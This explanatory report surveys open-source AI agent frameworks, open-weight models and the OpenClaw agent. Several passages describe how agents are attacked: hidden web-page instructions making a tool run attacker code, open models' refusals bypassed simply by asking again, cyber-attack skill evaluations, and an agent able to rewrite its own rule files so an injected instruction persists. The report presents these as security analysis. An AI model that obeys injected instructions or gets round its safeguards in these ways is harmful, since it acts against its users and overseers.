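Some GitHub projects buy stars. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study that identified six million suspected fake stars between 2019 and 2024, so they checked their own data. They flagged a star if at least two of three conditions held: the account was no more than seven days old, its profile was empty, or the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour. They flagged 27.7% of Langflow's stars, 16.8% of AutoGPT's and 5.9% of the stars for OpenAI's kit. The other 12 projects were below 5%, which the researchers treated as background noise.

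A flag doesn't prove fraud, because a project that goes viral can easily get 50 stars an hour from real people, and many people never fill in a GitHub profile.

AutoGPT's bursts of stars seem to have come from ordinary enthusiasm. Accounts with empty profiles gave 27.6% of all its stars. If buyers had used throwaway accounts to produce the bursts, that share should have been higher during the busy hours. The method flagged 30,655 stars in total, including every busy-hour star from an empty profile. Such accounts therefore gave at most 27.7% of the 110,803 busy-hour stars, almost exactly their overall share. A careful seller could have filled in the profiles, but the figures can be explained without one.

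In one place, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly write that 60.7% of AutoGPT's flagged stars arrived during surges. That figure is the share of all AutoGPT's stars that arrived in busy hours. There were 110,803 of these, more than three times the number of flagged stars.

Langflow's stars are harder to explain. Nearly 40,000 of them came from accounts no more than a week old, although the project never received more than 117 stars in an hour. The researchers suggest that publicity around IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company may have brought in new users, but they could not rule out a coordinated campaign.

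### Who came back

Contributor counts include people who fixed one typo and never returned, so Zhang and colleagues also measured retention. They checked how many of the people who first contributed to a project within 180 days of its creation contributed again over the following year.

AutoGPT had 431 of these early contributors. About 30% had returned after 30 days and still below 35% after 360 days, among the lowest rates in the study. About 45% of LangChain's 569 early contributors returned. That is roughly 256 people for LangChain and at most 150 for AutoGPT, a much smaller gap than the one in density.

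Microsoft's Agent Framework and Semantic Kernel had the highest retention, at 69% and 68%. However, 58% and 42% of their early contributors, respectively, appeared to work for Microsoft, so a good part of that retention was people doing their jobs. Only about 1% of LangChain's early contributors had visible ties to the company.

Zhang and colleagues argue that people left AutoGPT because it came out before safeguards such as automatic loop-stopping, better error handling and checkpoints for human approval became standard. The loops did put users off, but nobody asked the contributors why they left, and AutoGPT had prompted for human approval by default since April 2023. A backlog of pull requests may have mattered as much, because a programmer whose first change sat unread had little reason to write another. A new pull request arrived every two hours, according to AI Engineer's summary of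 Naihin's October 2023 talk.

The study also counted people who contributed to frameworks from more than one organisation. There were 590, just under 5% of all contributors, and 82.5% of them had worked on LangChain. LangChain's size explains part of this. If these people had picked projects at random, in proportion to each project's number of contributors, about 60% of them would have worked on LangChain. The rest probably reflects dependencies between the frameworks. CrewAI's developers originally built it on LangChain, and Langflow uses LangChain's components directly, so a programmer working on either may trace a bug to LangChain.

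### What other programs use

Wang and colleagues looked at use more directly in their December 2025 study of 1,575 agent projects. They searched GitHub for projects that described themselves as AI agents or assistants and had more than 10 stars and at least a few forks. They then counted the frameworks that developers named in their projects' tags and checked the files that list the software each project needs. They also recorded how many public repositories across GitHub depended on each framework.

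| Framework | Stars | Dependent repositories | Dependents per 1,000 stars | Projects in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 119,000 | 272,000 | 2,290 | 105 |
| LangGraph | 20,600 | 33,400 | 1,620 | 26 |
| LlamaIndex | 45,100 | 23,000 | 510 | 12 |
| CrewAI | 40,000 | 17,200 | 430 | 19 |
| AutoGen | 51,400 | 3,900 | 76 | 22 |
| MetaGPT | 59,200 | 119 | 2 | 2 |

MetaGPT had more stars than CrewAI but less than a hundredth as many dependents. Wang and colleagues report in both their text and their table that only two of the 1,575 projects used it. They give it 48,700 stars in the text and 59,200 in the table, probably because they took the two counts at different times. They suggest that its makers designed it mainly as a demonstration.

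BabyAGI, with 21,900 stars, appeared as a dependency in three projects. That count understates its influence, which came largely from people rewriting its loop in their own code. AutoGPT's absence from the ten frameworks is unsurprising, since people ran it as a program and other software had little reason to import it.

Even LangChain appeared in only 7% of the sampled projects. The tags may miss some users, but a figure this low suggests that many developers wrote their own agent loop or used something less well known.

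Wang and colleagues also report that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects combined two or more agent frameworks. That would be about 378 projects, but the ten leading frameworks appear only 199 times in the entire sample. The 96% must be based on a much broader definition of a framework.

### Side projects turn into companies

LangChain's founders started a company in February 2023, before AutoGPT existed, and raised $10 million that spring. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in October 2025 (Goldman 2025, *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn*). Thirteen months later it raised another $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion (Dina 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*). CapitalG, which led that round, belongs to Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google also offers a free agent kit.

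LangChain gives its library away and sells LangSmith, a separate platform for running, testing and monitoring agents made with any framework. Chase recalls that developers began complaining about the library in summer 2023. They could get started with it quickly, but it hid the prompts it sent, updates broke their programs, and they wanted more control. His team responded with LangGraph, released in early 2024, which has no hidden prompts and lets a person step in while an agent is running.

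Businesses using agents wanted some of the same things as safety researchers, such as logs, tests and points where a person could block an action. They also wanted to deploy agents quickly. LangChain told Dina's publication that Workday, which makes office software, had cut the time to deploy a new agent from five months to under a day. Even if better monitoring makes each agent safer, many more agents may be running.

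AutoGPT's company raised $12 million in October 2023. Redpoint, an investor, confirms on its page *AutoGPT* that it first invested that year. The company hired most of the project's maintainers, according to AI Engineer, and turned AutoGPT into a platform on which users build an agent out of blocks. A block might call a model, run a script, or choose between two paths according to a condition. The original agent is still available as AutoGPT Classic. Users of the platform lay out the steps in advance, whereas the 2023 agent left nearly every step to the model. The change gave up much of what had made the program famous, but it should also make the agent less likely to stray from its task.

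CrewAI followed in October 2024 with $18 million in funding, raised over two rounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI startup CrewAI closes $18M funding round* (2024). Nearly half of the Fortune 500 used its software, according to its press release, Insight Partners' *CrewAI Launches Multi-Agentic Platform to Deliver on the Promise of Generative AI* (2024). That could be true if only one employee at each company had tried it, so the 17,200 public repositories that depended on CrewAI by July 2025 are better evidence of use. Letta and Mem0 also built companies around their open-source memory systems.

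Download figures also need to be read with care. In October 2025, Chase reported that LangChain had 80 million downloads a month and a community of over a million developers. That is up to 80 downloads per developer each month, so most must come from automated systems that download the package again each time they rebuild a program.

### The laboratories build the same parts

While hobbyists were founding companies, OpenAI was adding features that did what their code had done. It introduced function calling in June 2023, and Willison's blog note *OpenAI*, published the same day, described the feature as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". The developer's own code still ran each function the model requested.

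The Assistants API went further that November. It could store conversations, split up and embed documents, search them for relevant passages, and run the model's Python code in a sandbox on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI advertised this as "heavy lifting that you previously had to do yourself". LangChain, LlamaIndex, Pinecone and AutoGPT had each supplied some of these features in the spring.

An agent that used all of the new service's features depended on OpenAI for its memory and workspace as well as its model, which gave the company more places to notice or stop misuse. But developers could ignore the service and keep their own loops, and on the same day OpenAI made those loops much cheaper to run. The 50-step AutoGPT run that had cost $10.50 at GPT-4's launch prices would have cost $3.75 with the new GPT-4 Turbo.

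Large companies later released complete open-source agent frameworks. Microsoft had started early, with Semantic Kernel in February 2023 and AutoGen that August, and has since merged the two designs into Agent Framework. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, began smolagents in December 2024. OpenAI and Google followed in March and April 2025, about two years after AutoGPT.

Their makers' fame helped these kits less than one might expect. After six months, OpenAI's kit had 15,080 stars and Google's had 14,204, each around half of what LangChain had at the same age. Like Richards, the laboratories gave up control of their code by publishing it, but they kept control of their models.

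### How one flaw reaches many programs

When a program uses a library, it also gets the library's mistakes. An agent framework might include a calculator that runs whatever formula the model writes as code. If the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, the model might write other code instead of a formula, and the calculator would run that too. If a thousand programs use this calculator, they all have the flaw, and most of their developers will never have read the faulty line.

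Researchers found flaws of this general kind soon after the boom. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarises a study that found 13 flaws in six frameworks for language model programs. Twelve could let an attacker run their own code on somebody else's computer. The same researchers tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable, again mostly to attackers running code. An attacker could exploit these flaws just by feeding text to the model.

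*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by a separate group, collected 529 publicly reported flaws from 77 projects, including some from GitHub's security advisories and the public CVE list of known flaws. About half were in the application layer, which includes chat interfaces and agent frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGPT. Ordinary software flaws not specific to language models, such as poor access control, made up 81.5% of the total. Only 24 flaws came from programs trusting a model's output too much. However, two thirds of the reports came from huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws, so the totals partly reflect where rewards were offered.

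*Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) also traces many security failures in agents to tools that pass untrusted text to dangerous operations, permissions that are too broad, and passwords left in files. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to protect a password in a public file. The paper's scanner for these kinds of mistakes found 40 of 42 known flaws in a set of 22 test samples and raised six false alarms. The test was small, but the scanner takes less than a second, so a framework's maintainers could run something like it on every proposed change.

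Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined 63,243 language model services that anyone could reach over the internet to see how many people had installed fixes. Of these services, 45.6% (about 28,800) had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely, and over 70% of those flaws were serious.

More than 90% of the vulnerable services ran one of three programs: Ollama, which runs open-weight models on a user's own computer; Open WebUI, a chat interface; or Dify, a platform for building AI applications. The result shows how often people leave AI software unpatched after a fix has been published. It doesn't measure LangChain's safety, because a scan from outside can detect a whole program like Ollama but usually can't detect which libraries a website's code uses.

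Agent frameworks also depend on other packages, so a developer who adds one may be adding dozens of packages they didn't choose. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) traced the outside packages used by 52 open-source language model projects and found that security flaws in them tended to be more severe than those in Python packages generally.

### How a fix spreads, and where it stops

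A fix can travel along the same routes as the flaw, but only where somebody has kept the connection to the original code.

| How somebody uses the code | What happens when the maintainers publish a fix |
|---|---|
| Through a website that runs it for them | The website's owner installs the fix once for everybody |
| As a dependency, accepting newer versions | The next installation brings in the fix |
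| As a dependency, fixed at one exact version | Nothing changes until somebody edits the version number |
| As a fork | Nothing changes until the fork's owner copies the fix across |
| As an independent rewrite | The fix doesn't apply, though the rewrite may have the same flaw |

Developers have good reasons to stay on an exact version. Wang and colleagues studied agent projects and found that incompatible versions caused trouble in more than 23% of them. Someone whose agent broke after the last update may well put off the next one, even if it fixes a security hole.

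Forks are worse off. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025), a study of known flaws that persist in copied code, observes that making a fork takes one click, but changes in the original seldom reach long-lived forks. An abandoned fork gets no fixes at all, and forks still under development can miss fixes too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) looked at forks whose owners had continued to develop them separately. A manual check of 153 security-related cases confirmed 83 potential flaws that one copy had fixed and another had not.

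Many copies of AutoGPT stopped being updated. One user's fork still displayed the April 2023 instructions when an archive stored the page in August 2026. According to those instructions, users should download the stable release because the main version "may often be in a broken state", and a fork normally starts as a copy of that main version. Another old fork has later instructions, from Significant Gravitas' *AutoGPT*, for downloading the code from the original project. Anyone who followed them would get Richards's current version instead of the fork's code.

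Publishing a fix can even put people with old copies at greater risk, because attackers can read the fix and work out what was wrong. But this risk is easy to exaggerate. Most of AutoGPT's roughly 46,000 forks are probably kept as bookmarks and never run, so they can't be attacked. A flaw may also be irrelevant to a particular copy. *Did You Forkget It?* reports that the maintainer of one Linux fork said certain flaws didn't affect it because they concerned a type of processor the fork didn't support.

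### What a library's maintainers can control

LangChain's maintainers can change how a very large number of programs behave, but they can't prevent people from building agents without safeguards. Someone could write a short loop like BabyAGI's or use an old copy of LangChain.

The maintainers have more influence over people who mean no harm, because most programmers keep a library's defaults unless they have a reason to change them. Agents that fail to stop are an example. In 2025, two years after AutoGPT's users complained of endless loops, Wang and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the failures in developers' discussions involved agents that didn't end their tasks properly. In about 8% of cases, an agent kept calling tools or other agents until it hit a built-in limit on the number of steps. The limit ended the run and prevented further charges even if no one was watching.

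Human approval depends more on the developer. LangGraph lets a programmer set breakpoints where an agent waits for a person to review its next step, which Wang and colleagues consider particularly suitable for finance and medicine. But the programmer decides where the breakpoints go and can leave them out. AutoGPT was stricter, asking before every command by default. A library used in 33,400 public repositories could spread such a default much further than AutoGPT did, but its customers might not want agents that constantly stopped to ask permission.

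Commercial success has at least made the maintainers easier to find. In spring 2023, a government that wanted safer defaults would have had to contact hobbyists through their personal GitHub accounts. In 2026 it could write to LangChain, which has 435 employees, or to Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. These companies could add a step limit or an approval prompt to their next releases, and developers who accept updates would get it automatically.

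LangChain would find it hard to take a feature away from its users. When it rebuilt its library for version 1.0 in October 2025, it kept the old version available as langchain-classic and promised to support it for an extended period because so many programs relied on it. If the company decided that part of the library was too dangerous to offer, users could keep using the copies they already had.

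## Open coding agents and open-weight models in 2024

Anyone with an old copy of LangChain or AutoGPT still needed a capable model to run it, and in 2023 that meant paying OpenAI or one of its few competitors. People became less dependent on the laboratories in 2024, when developers outside them published coding agents about as good as the best-known private one, and several companies released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models came close to GPT-4 and then passed it.

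### Devin and the agents that followed it

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, a closed-source agent that writes software. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) described a system that had a shell, a code editor and a browser inside a sandbox and could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions".

Three days later Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gave Devin's score on SWE-bench, a test built from 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 popular Python projects. For each issue, the agent receives the text and a copy of the project from that time, and has to edit the code so that it passes the tests that came with the developers' fix. Devin worked alone for up to 45 minutes on each of 570 issues and solved 79, or 13.86%. The best earlier score was 4.80%, from a model that had been given a list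 of the files to edit.

Two open projects soon offered something similar. Volunteers started OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) cites the project's first-anniversary post, from March 2025, so the work must have begun within 19 days of Devin's announcement. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges Devin as the inspiration. A group at Princeton released the code for the other project, SWE-agent, on 2 April and published a paper in May.

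Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) reported in *SWE-agent* that their agent solved 286 of the 2,294 issues, or 12.47%, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Devin's score was higher, but it came from a random sample of 570 issues, about a quarter of the test. The margin of error for a sample that size is nearly three points either way, so Devin's score on the whole test could have been anywhere from about 11% to 17%, and these results don't show which agent was better.

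The lag from private demonstration to open equivalent was therefore 21 days to the release of SWE-agent's code, or about two months to the full results. Neither figure measures how long it takes to copy Devin, because the Princeton group was already close to building a similar agent when Cognition announced its own. Several of the group's members had created SWE-bench, and one of them, Shunyu Yao, was lead author on the *ReAct* paper. OpenDevin did set out to copy Devin, and it had the advantage of SWE-agent's file-editing tools, which it adapted.

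### How purpose-built commands helped the model

SWE-agent runs the ReAct loop of thought, action and observation. The Princeton group added commands designed for a language model. An ordinary Linux shell suits people, who can skim long output, but a model has to process every line, and irrelevant lines use up its context window and can distract it. The shell also has no simple way to change a few lines in the middle of a file, and it often prints nothing when a command succeeds.

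Yang and colleagues left the shell available and put a handful of simpler commands on top. Fixing a bug would go roughly like this:

1. The model searches the project for a function named in the bug report. The scaffold returns at most 50 matches. If there are more, it shows none and suggests a narrower search.
2. The model opens a file. The scaffold displays up to 100 numbered lines and states how many lie above and below.
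3. The model replaces, say, lines 404 to 407 in a single command. The scaffold checks the syntax, and if the edit would break the program, it discards the edit and explains the error. Otherwise it shows the new version.
4. The model runs the program, reads the result and edits again if necessary.

The scaffold also cuts all but the last five results to a single line each, which keeps the prompt short and removes outdated copies of the file.

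To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed or changed them one at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 of SWE-bench's more self-contained bug fixes.

| Version of the scaffold | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Whole file displayed instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
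| Plain shell only | 11.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The smaller differences, of seven or nine issues, may be partly luck, but the edit command clearly helped. A search tool that showed one match at a time, as many editors for human programmers do, did worse than having no special search, because the model tended to go through every match until it reached its spending limit or ran out of context.

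SWE-agent's syntax check addresses the compounding errors that had been a persistent problem for AutoGPT. More than half of SWE-agent's runs on the full test included at least one failed edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance after a single failure.

In their introduction, Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent scored 10.7 points higher than a plain shell agent that had no worked example in its prompt. When both had one, the gain was seven points, from 11% to 18%. This is still a large improvement, given that the model itself was unchanged.

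### Comparing the SWE-bench scores

People often quoted SWE-bench scores without naming the test set or the model. The same agent can score one and a half times as high on the easier set, so the table lists the sets separately.

| Test set | System | Base model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 2,294 issues | SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Full, 2,294 issues | SWE-agent | Claude 3 Opus | 10.5% |
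| Full, 2,294 issues | One prompt, no agent | Claude 3 Opus | 3.8% |
| Random 570 from the full set | Devin | Not disclosed | 13.9% |
| Lite, 300 issues | SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 18.0% |
| Lite, 300 issues | SWE-agent | Claude 3 Opus | 13.0% |
| Lite, 300 issues | OpenHands | GPT-4o | 22.0% |
| Lite, 300 issues | OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% |
| Lite, 300 issues | OpenHands | GPT-4o mini | 7.0% |

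Nobody had published a Devin score on the Lite set, so OpenHands' 26% can't be compared with Devin's performance. OpenHands and SWE-agent ran on different models, so their scores don't establish which was the better scaffold. A fairer comparison is with Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 27.3% of the issues and OpenHands solved 22.0%, a difference of 16 issues. Wang and colleagues had aimed for a general agent that could also browse the web and answer questions, and they accepted that specialized systems might beat it at particular jobs.

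OpenHands also improved on AutoGPT in a way the scores don't measure, by running the agent's commands in a sandbox by default. AutoGPT only recommended using one. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes that OpenHands also logs each action and its result. A user with a copy of the code can remove both the sandbox and the logging, as with AutoGPT's approval prompt.

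By November 2025 the leading models were solving about four fifths of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue version of SWE-bench that people had checked for unfair questions. That leaves little room to measure further progress in 2026. Some questions in the original SWE-bench were impossible. For example, Cognition found one with a hidden test that required the exact wording of an error message, which the agent had no way of knowing.

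Open agents have become useful at work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But in 2024, every successful open coding agent in the table depended on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and either company could have cut it off.

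### From the LLaMA leak to models that could run agents

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, which let anyone download them. By the time AutoGPT appeared at the end of March, hobbyists already had LLaMA on their own computers.

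Meta then stopped trying to restrict access in this way. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a licence that let nearly all companies use it commercially. Other developers followed. In July 2024 Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can be used to compare these models with the original GPT-4. The original GPT-4 scores 126.0.

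| Open-weight model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 103.5 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 111.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 121.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |

The scores are uncertain by several points. Mixtral 8x22B was already about level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.8. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4's launch, scored higher than both versions of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

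A model could have a good average score and still be a poor agent. Vicuna, a model based on LLaMA, had failed every shopping task and household game in the 2023 tests. In spring 2024 Yang and colleagues tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder in SWE-agent and found their performance "subpar". One reason was Llama 3's context window of about 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of GPT-4 Turbo's.

By the end of 2024, an AutoGPT user could probably have replaced GPT-4 with a downloaded model of similar ability, but the agent would still have failed most of the time. Dependable agents took longer. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used" DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the contrast they draw with the models of summer 2026 fits the other evidence.

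Some downloadable models are also too large to run at home. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. Home users have to use smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less.

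### How far behind open weights are now

The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is that open-weight models are about three months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Epoch AI uses a more elaborate method. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. By this test, an open model has caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled data. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average gap grows to six months.

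Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter version. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Gemini 3 Pro had come out five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The gap then grew each day until a better open model appeared.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks, from January 2023 | 3 months |
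| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber-attack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber-attack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores of earlier proprietary models | 3 months |

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Epoch AI thinks its method probably understates the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models.

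The cyber figures are the most relevant to safety. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. It was also tested on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

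In AISI's internal tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The US standards agency NIST reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. It found that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, while its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. It found the open models' safeguards easy to bypass. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, as it sometimes did, the testers asked again. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer has no other safeguards.

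The preparation time may also be too short for ordinary repairs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but Firefox's users had not yet received them.

### Additions that substitute for training

Open weights and open scaffolds reinforce each other if a scaffold can make up for a weaker model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues argued that scaffolds often can in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023). They reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including tools, better prompts, small amounts of extra training and scaffolds such as AutoGPT.

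To compare techniques tested on different benchmarks, they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power *C* scores *p*, and the same model with the addition scores *p*\*. Let *C*′ be the amount of computing power it would take to train a model that scores *p*\* without the addition. Then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

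A gain of 5 means that the addition helps as much, on that benchmark, as training with five times the computing power.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of LATS, a scaffold that has the model write several candidate programs, tests them, has the model reflect on the failures, and continues from the most promising attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. They estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5. Since GPT-4 still scored lower, the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's later estimates for the two models put the ratio nearer eight, which would lower this figure a little.

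LATS needed no extra training, but it used about 80 times as much computing power per problem as a plain answer. If a plain answer cost a tenth of a cent, an answer with LATS would cost eight cents. One person with one problem could easily afford that, though it would be expensive for a company with millions of customers. Training GPT-4 had cost perhaps $50 million in computing power alone.

Most of the additions in the review had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, these shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Thousands of organisations can afford to improve a frontier model that only a few could afford to train. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer, in which a laboratory takes precautions before its model reaches a dangerous level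 of capability, because other people may improve it later.

The individual numbers are rough, because the researchers ran no experiments of their own and most of their figures are lower bounds taken from other people's results. Each gain also applies only to a particular kind of task. On arithmetic and factual questions, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat a model trained with 20 times as much computing power. Its translations hardly improved, although it also had a translation tool.

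### What a scaffold adds to a weak model

With LATS, the weaker model performed about as well as the stronger one, but people can also use LATS with the stronger model. The OpenHands results suggest that the benefit also depends on the model's ability. In ML-Bench, one of the OpenHands tests, agents write code that carries out machine-learning tasks.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
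| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.1% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 76.5% |

The OpenHands runs covered 68 tasks, so GPT-3.5's improvement amounts to one or two tasks, while the stronger models gained 25 or more. On a separate test of 144 jobs in a Linux shell, GPT-3.5 scored 11.8% with OpenHands and 32.6% with a simpler agent. OpenHands requires a model to write correct code at every step and interpret the errors, and a model that can't do this gains little from better tools. The same pattern appears on SWE-bench Lite, where GPT-4o mini solved only a third as many issues as GPT-4o in the same scaffold.

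This is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' observation that many additions only start to work once a model is large enough, but it changes what their argument implies for open weights. A scaffold can't turn every downloaded model into a capable agent, but once an open model is good enough, all the scaffolds that people have already published start working with it. A laboratory assessing an open release would need a larger safety buffer than one offering the same model through an API, because it can't tighten access if someone later finds a better scaffold.

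### Computing power as a remaining chokepoint

Running a free model still requires chips. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Beijing company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, which would let other companies run it on their own machines.

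Those hosting companies have some of the power that OpenAI had over AutoGPT, because they can see what customers send and can close accounts. But several of them can offer the same model, so if one turns a customer away, the customer can go to another or rent chips and run a private copy.

The need for computing power does little to restrain a single misuser. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Computing power is a much greater constraint on running thousands of agents at once, and a greater one still on training the next model.

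The United States has been using that limit against Chinese laboratories, which make most of the leading open-weight models. It already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule of November 2026 covers this remote access.

If losing rented chips doubled the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to twelve, and Moonshot were the only source of good open models, the average lag would grow by about three months, because Moonshot's latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The lag would grow further if each new model were also weaker for lack of chips. But Moonshot has competitors outside China, such as Amazon, whose Ergo was less than three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. A chip rule also can't take back the models people have already downloaded, which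 will run on whatever chips their owners have.

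## OpenClaw, from November 2025

By late 2025 hobbyists could choose among far stronger models, open and closed, and one of their programs became even more popular than AutoGPT. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it as Warelay on 24 November 2025. He renamed it Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and finally, on 30 January 2026, OpenClaw. Its rise is the closest parallel to spring 2023, but this time a model company, a government and several employers tried to restrict how people used it.

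Steinberger, like the makers of AutoGPT and BabyAGI, wanted the tool for himself. OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation describes a weekend project he started because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed. According to Fortune (2026), he kept going because of the "magic" of seeing agents solve problems he hadn't programmed them for, such as transcribing voice messages. Fortune also reports that by February he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. According to Claw Times's summary of a later interview with AFP, he said a large company could not have produced OpenClaw because its internal reviewers would have rejected it. He needed nobody's approval, and he released the code under the same permissive MIT licence as LangChain.

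### An agent that stays on

OpenClaw runs much the same loop as AutoGPT, but it runs all day, and people reach it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. Its core is the gateway, a program on the user's computer. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that the gateway manages conversations, messaging channels and tools, and stores all its data there. Flight check-in is one of the jobs its fans mention. When a user asks for this on WhatsApp, the gateway gives the model the message and the stored notes, runs the loop until the model writes a reply, and sends the reply to WhatsApp. If the user mentioned liking aisle seats, the agent can save that for next time.

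OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files. *Agents Unleashed* lists five: four cover the user, the agent's identity, its tools and the rules for its behaviour, and the fifth tells the agent when and how to connect to other applications. The fifth file lets the agent start work without a message from anyone. Both the user and the agent can edit the files, so the agent can rewrite its own rules, and a malicious instruction that got into them could last as long as one in MemGPT's notepad.

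Users add abilities to OpenClaw through skills, which are mostly plain-language instructions for doing a job, including which tools to use. Users can write a skill, download one from a public registry called ClawHub, or ask the agent to write it, according to All Things Open. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) distinguishes the new generation of agents by their ability to extend themselves, either by installing other people's skills or by changing their own code. AutoGPT could also write and run its own programs, but its model was rarely good enough to make this useful.

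The user also chooses the model. The defaults in *Agents Unleashed* are Anthropic's Claude Opus and an open-weight Llama model from Meta. Chinese developers have adapted OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models. NVIDIA offers a version, NemoClaw, that installs OpenClaw with open-weight models, so a user with suitable hardware doesn't need an AI lab's API.

### Growth compared with AutoGPT

OpenClaw had more than 179,000 stars and 29,600 forks at some point in February 2026. By May it had passed 360,000 stars and was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. Each project's age in the table is measured from its first publication.

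| Age | OpenClaw's stars | AutoGPT's stars |
|---|---|---|
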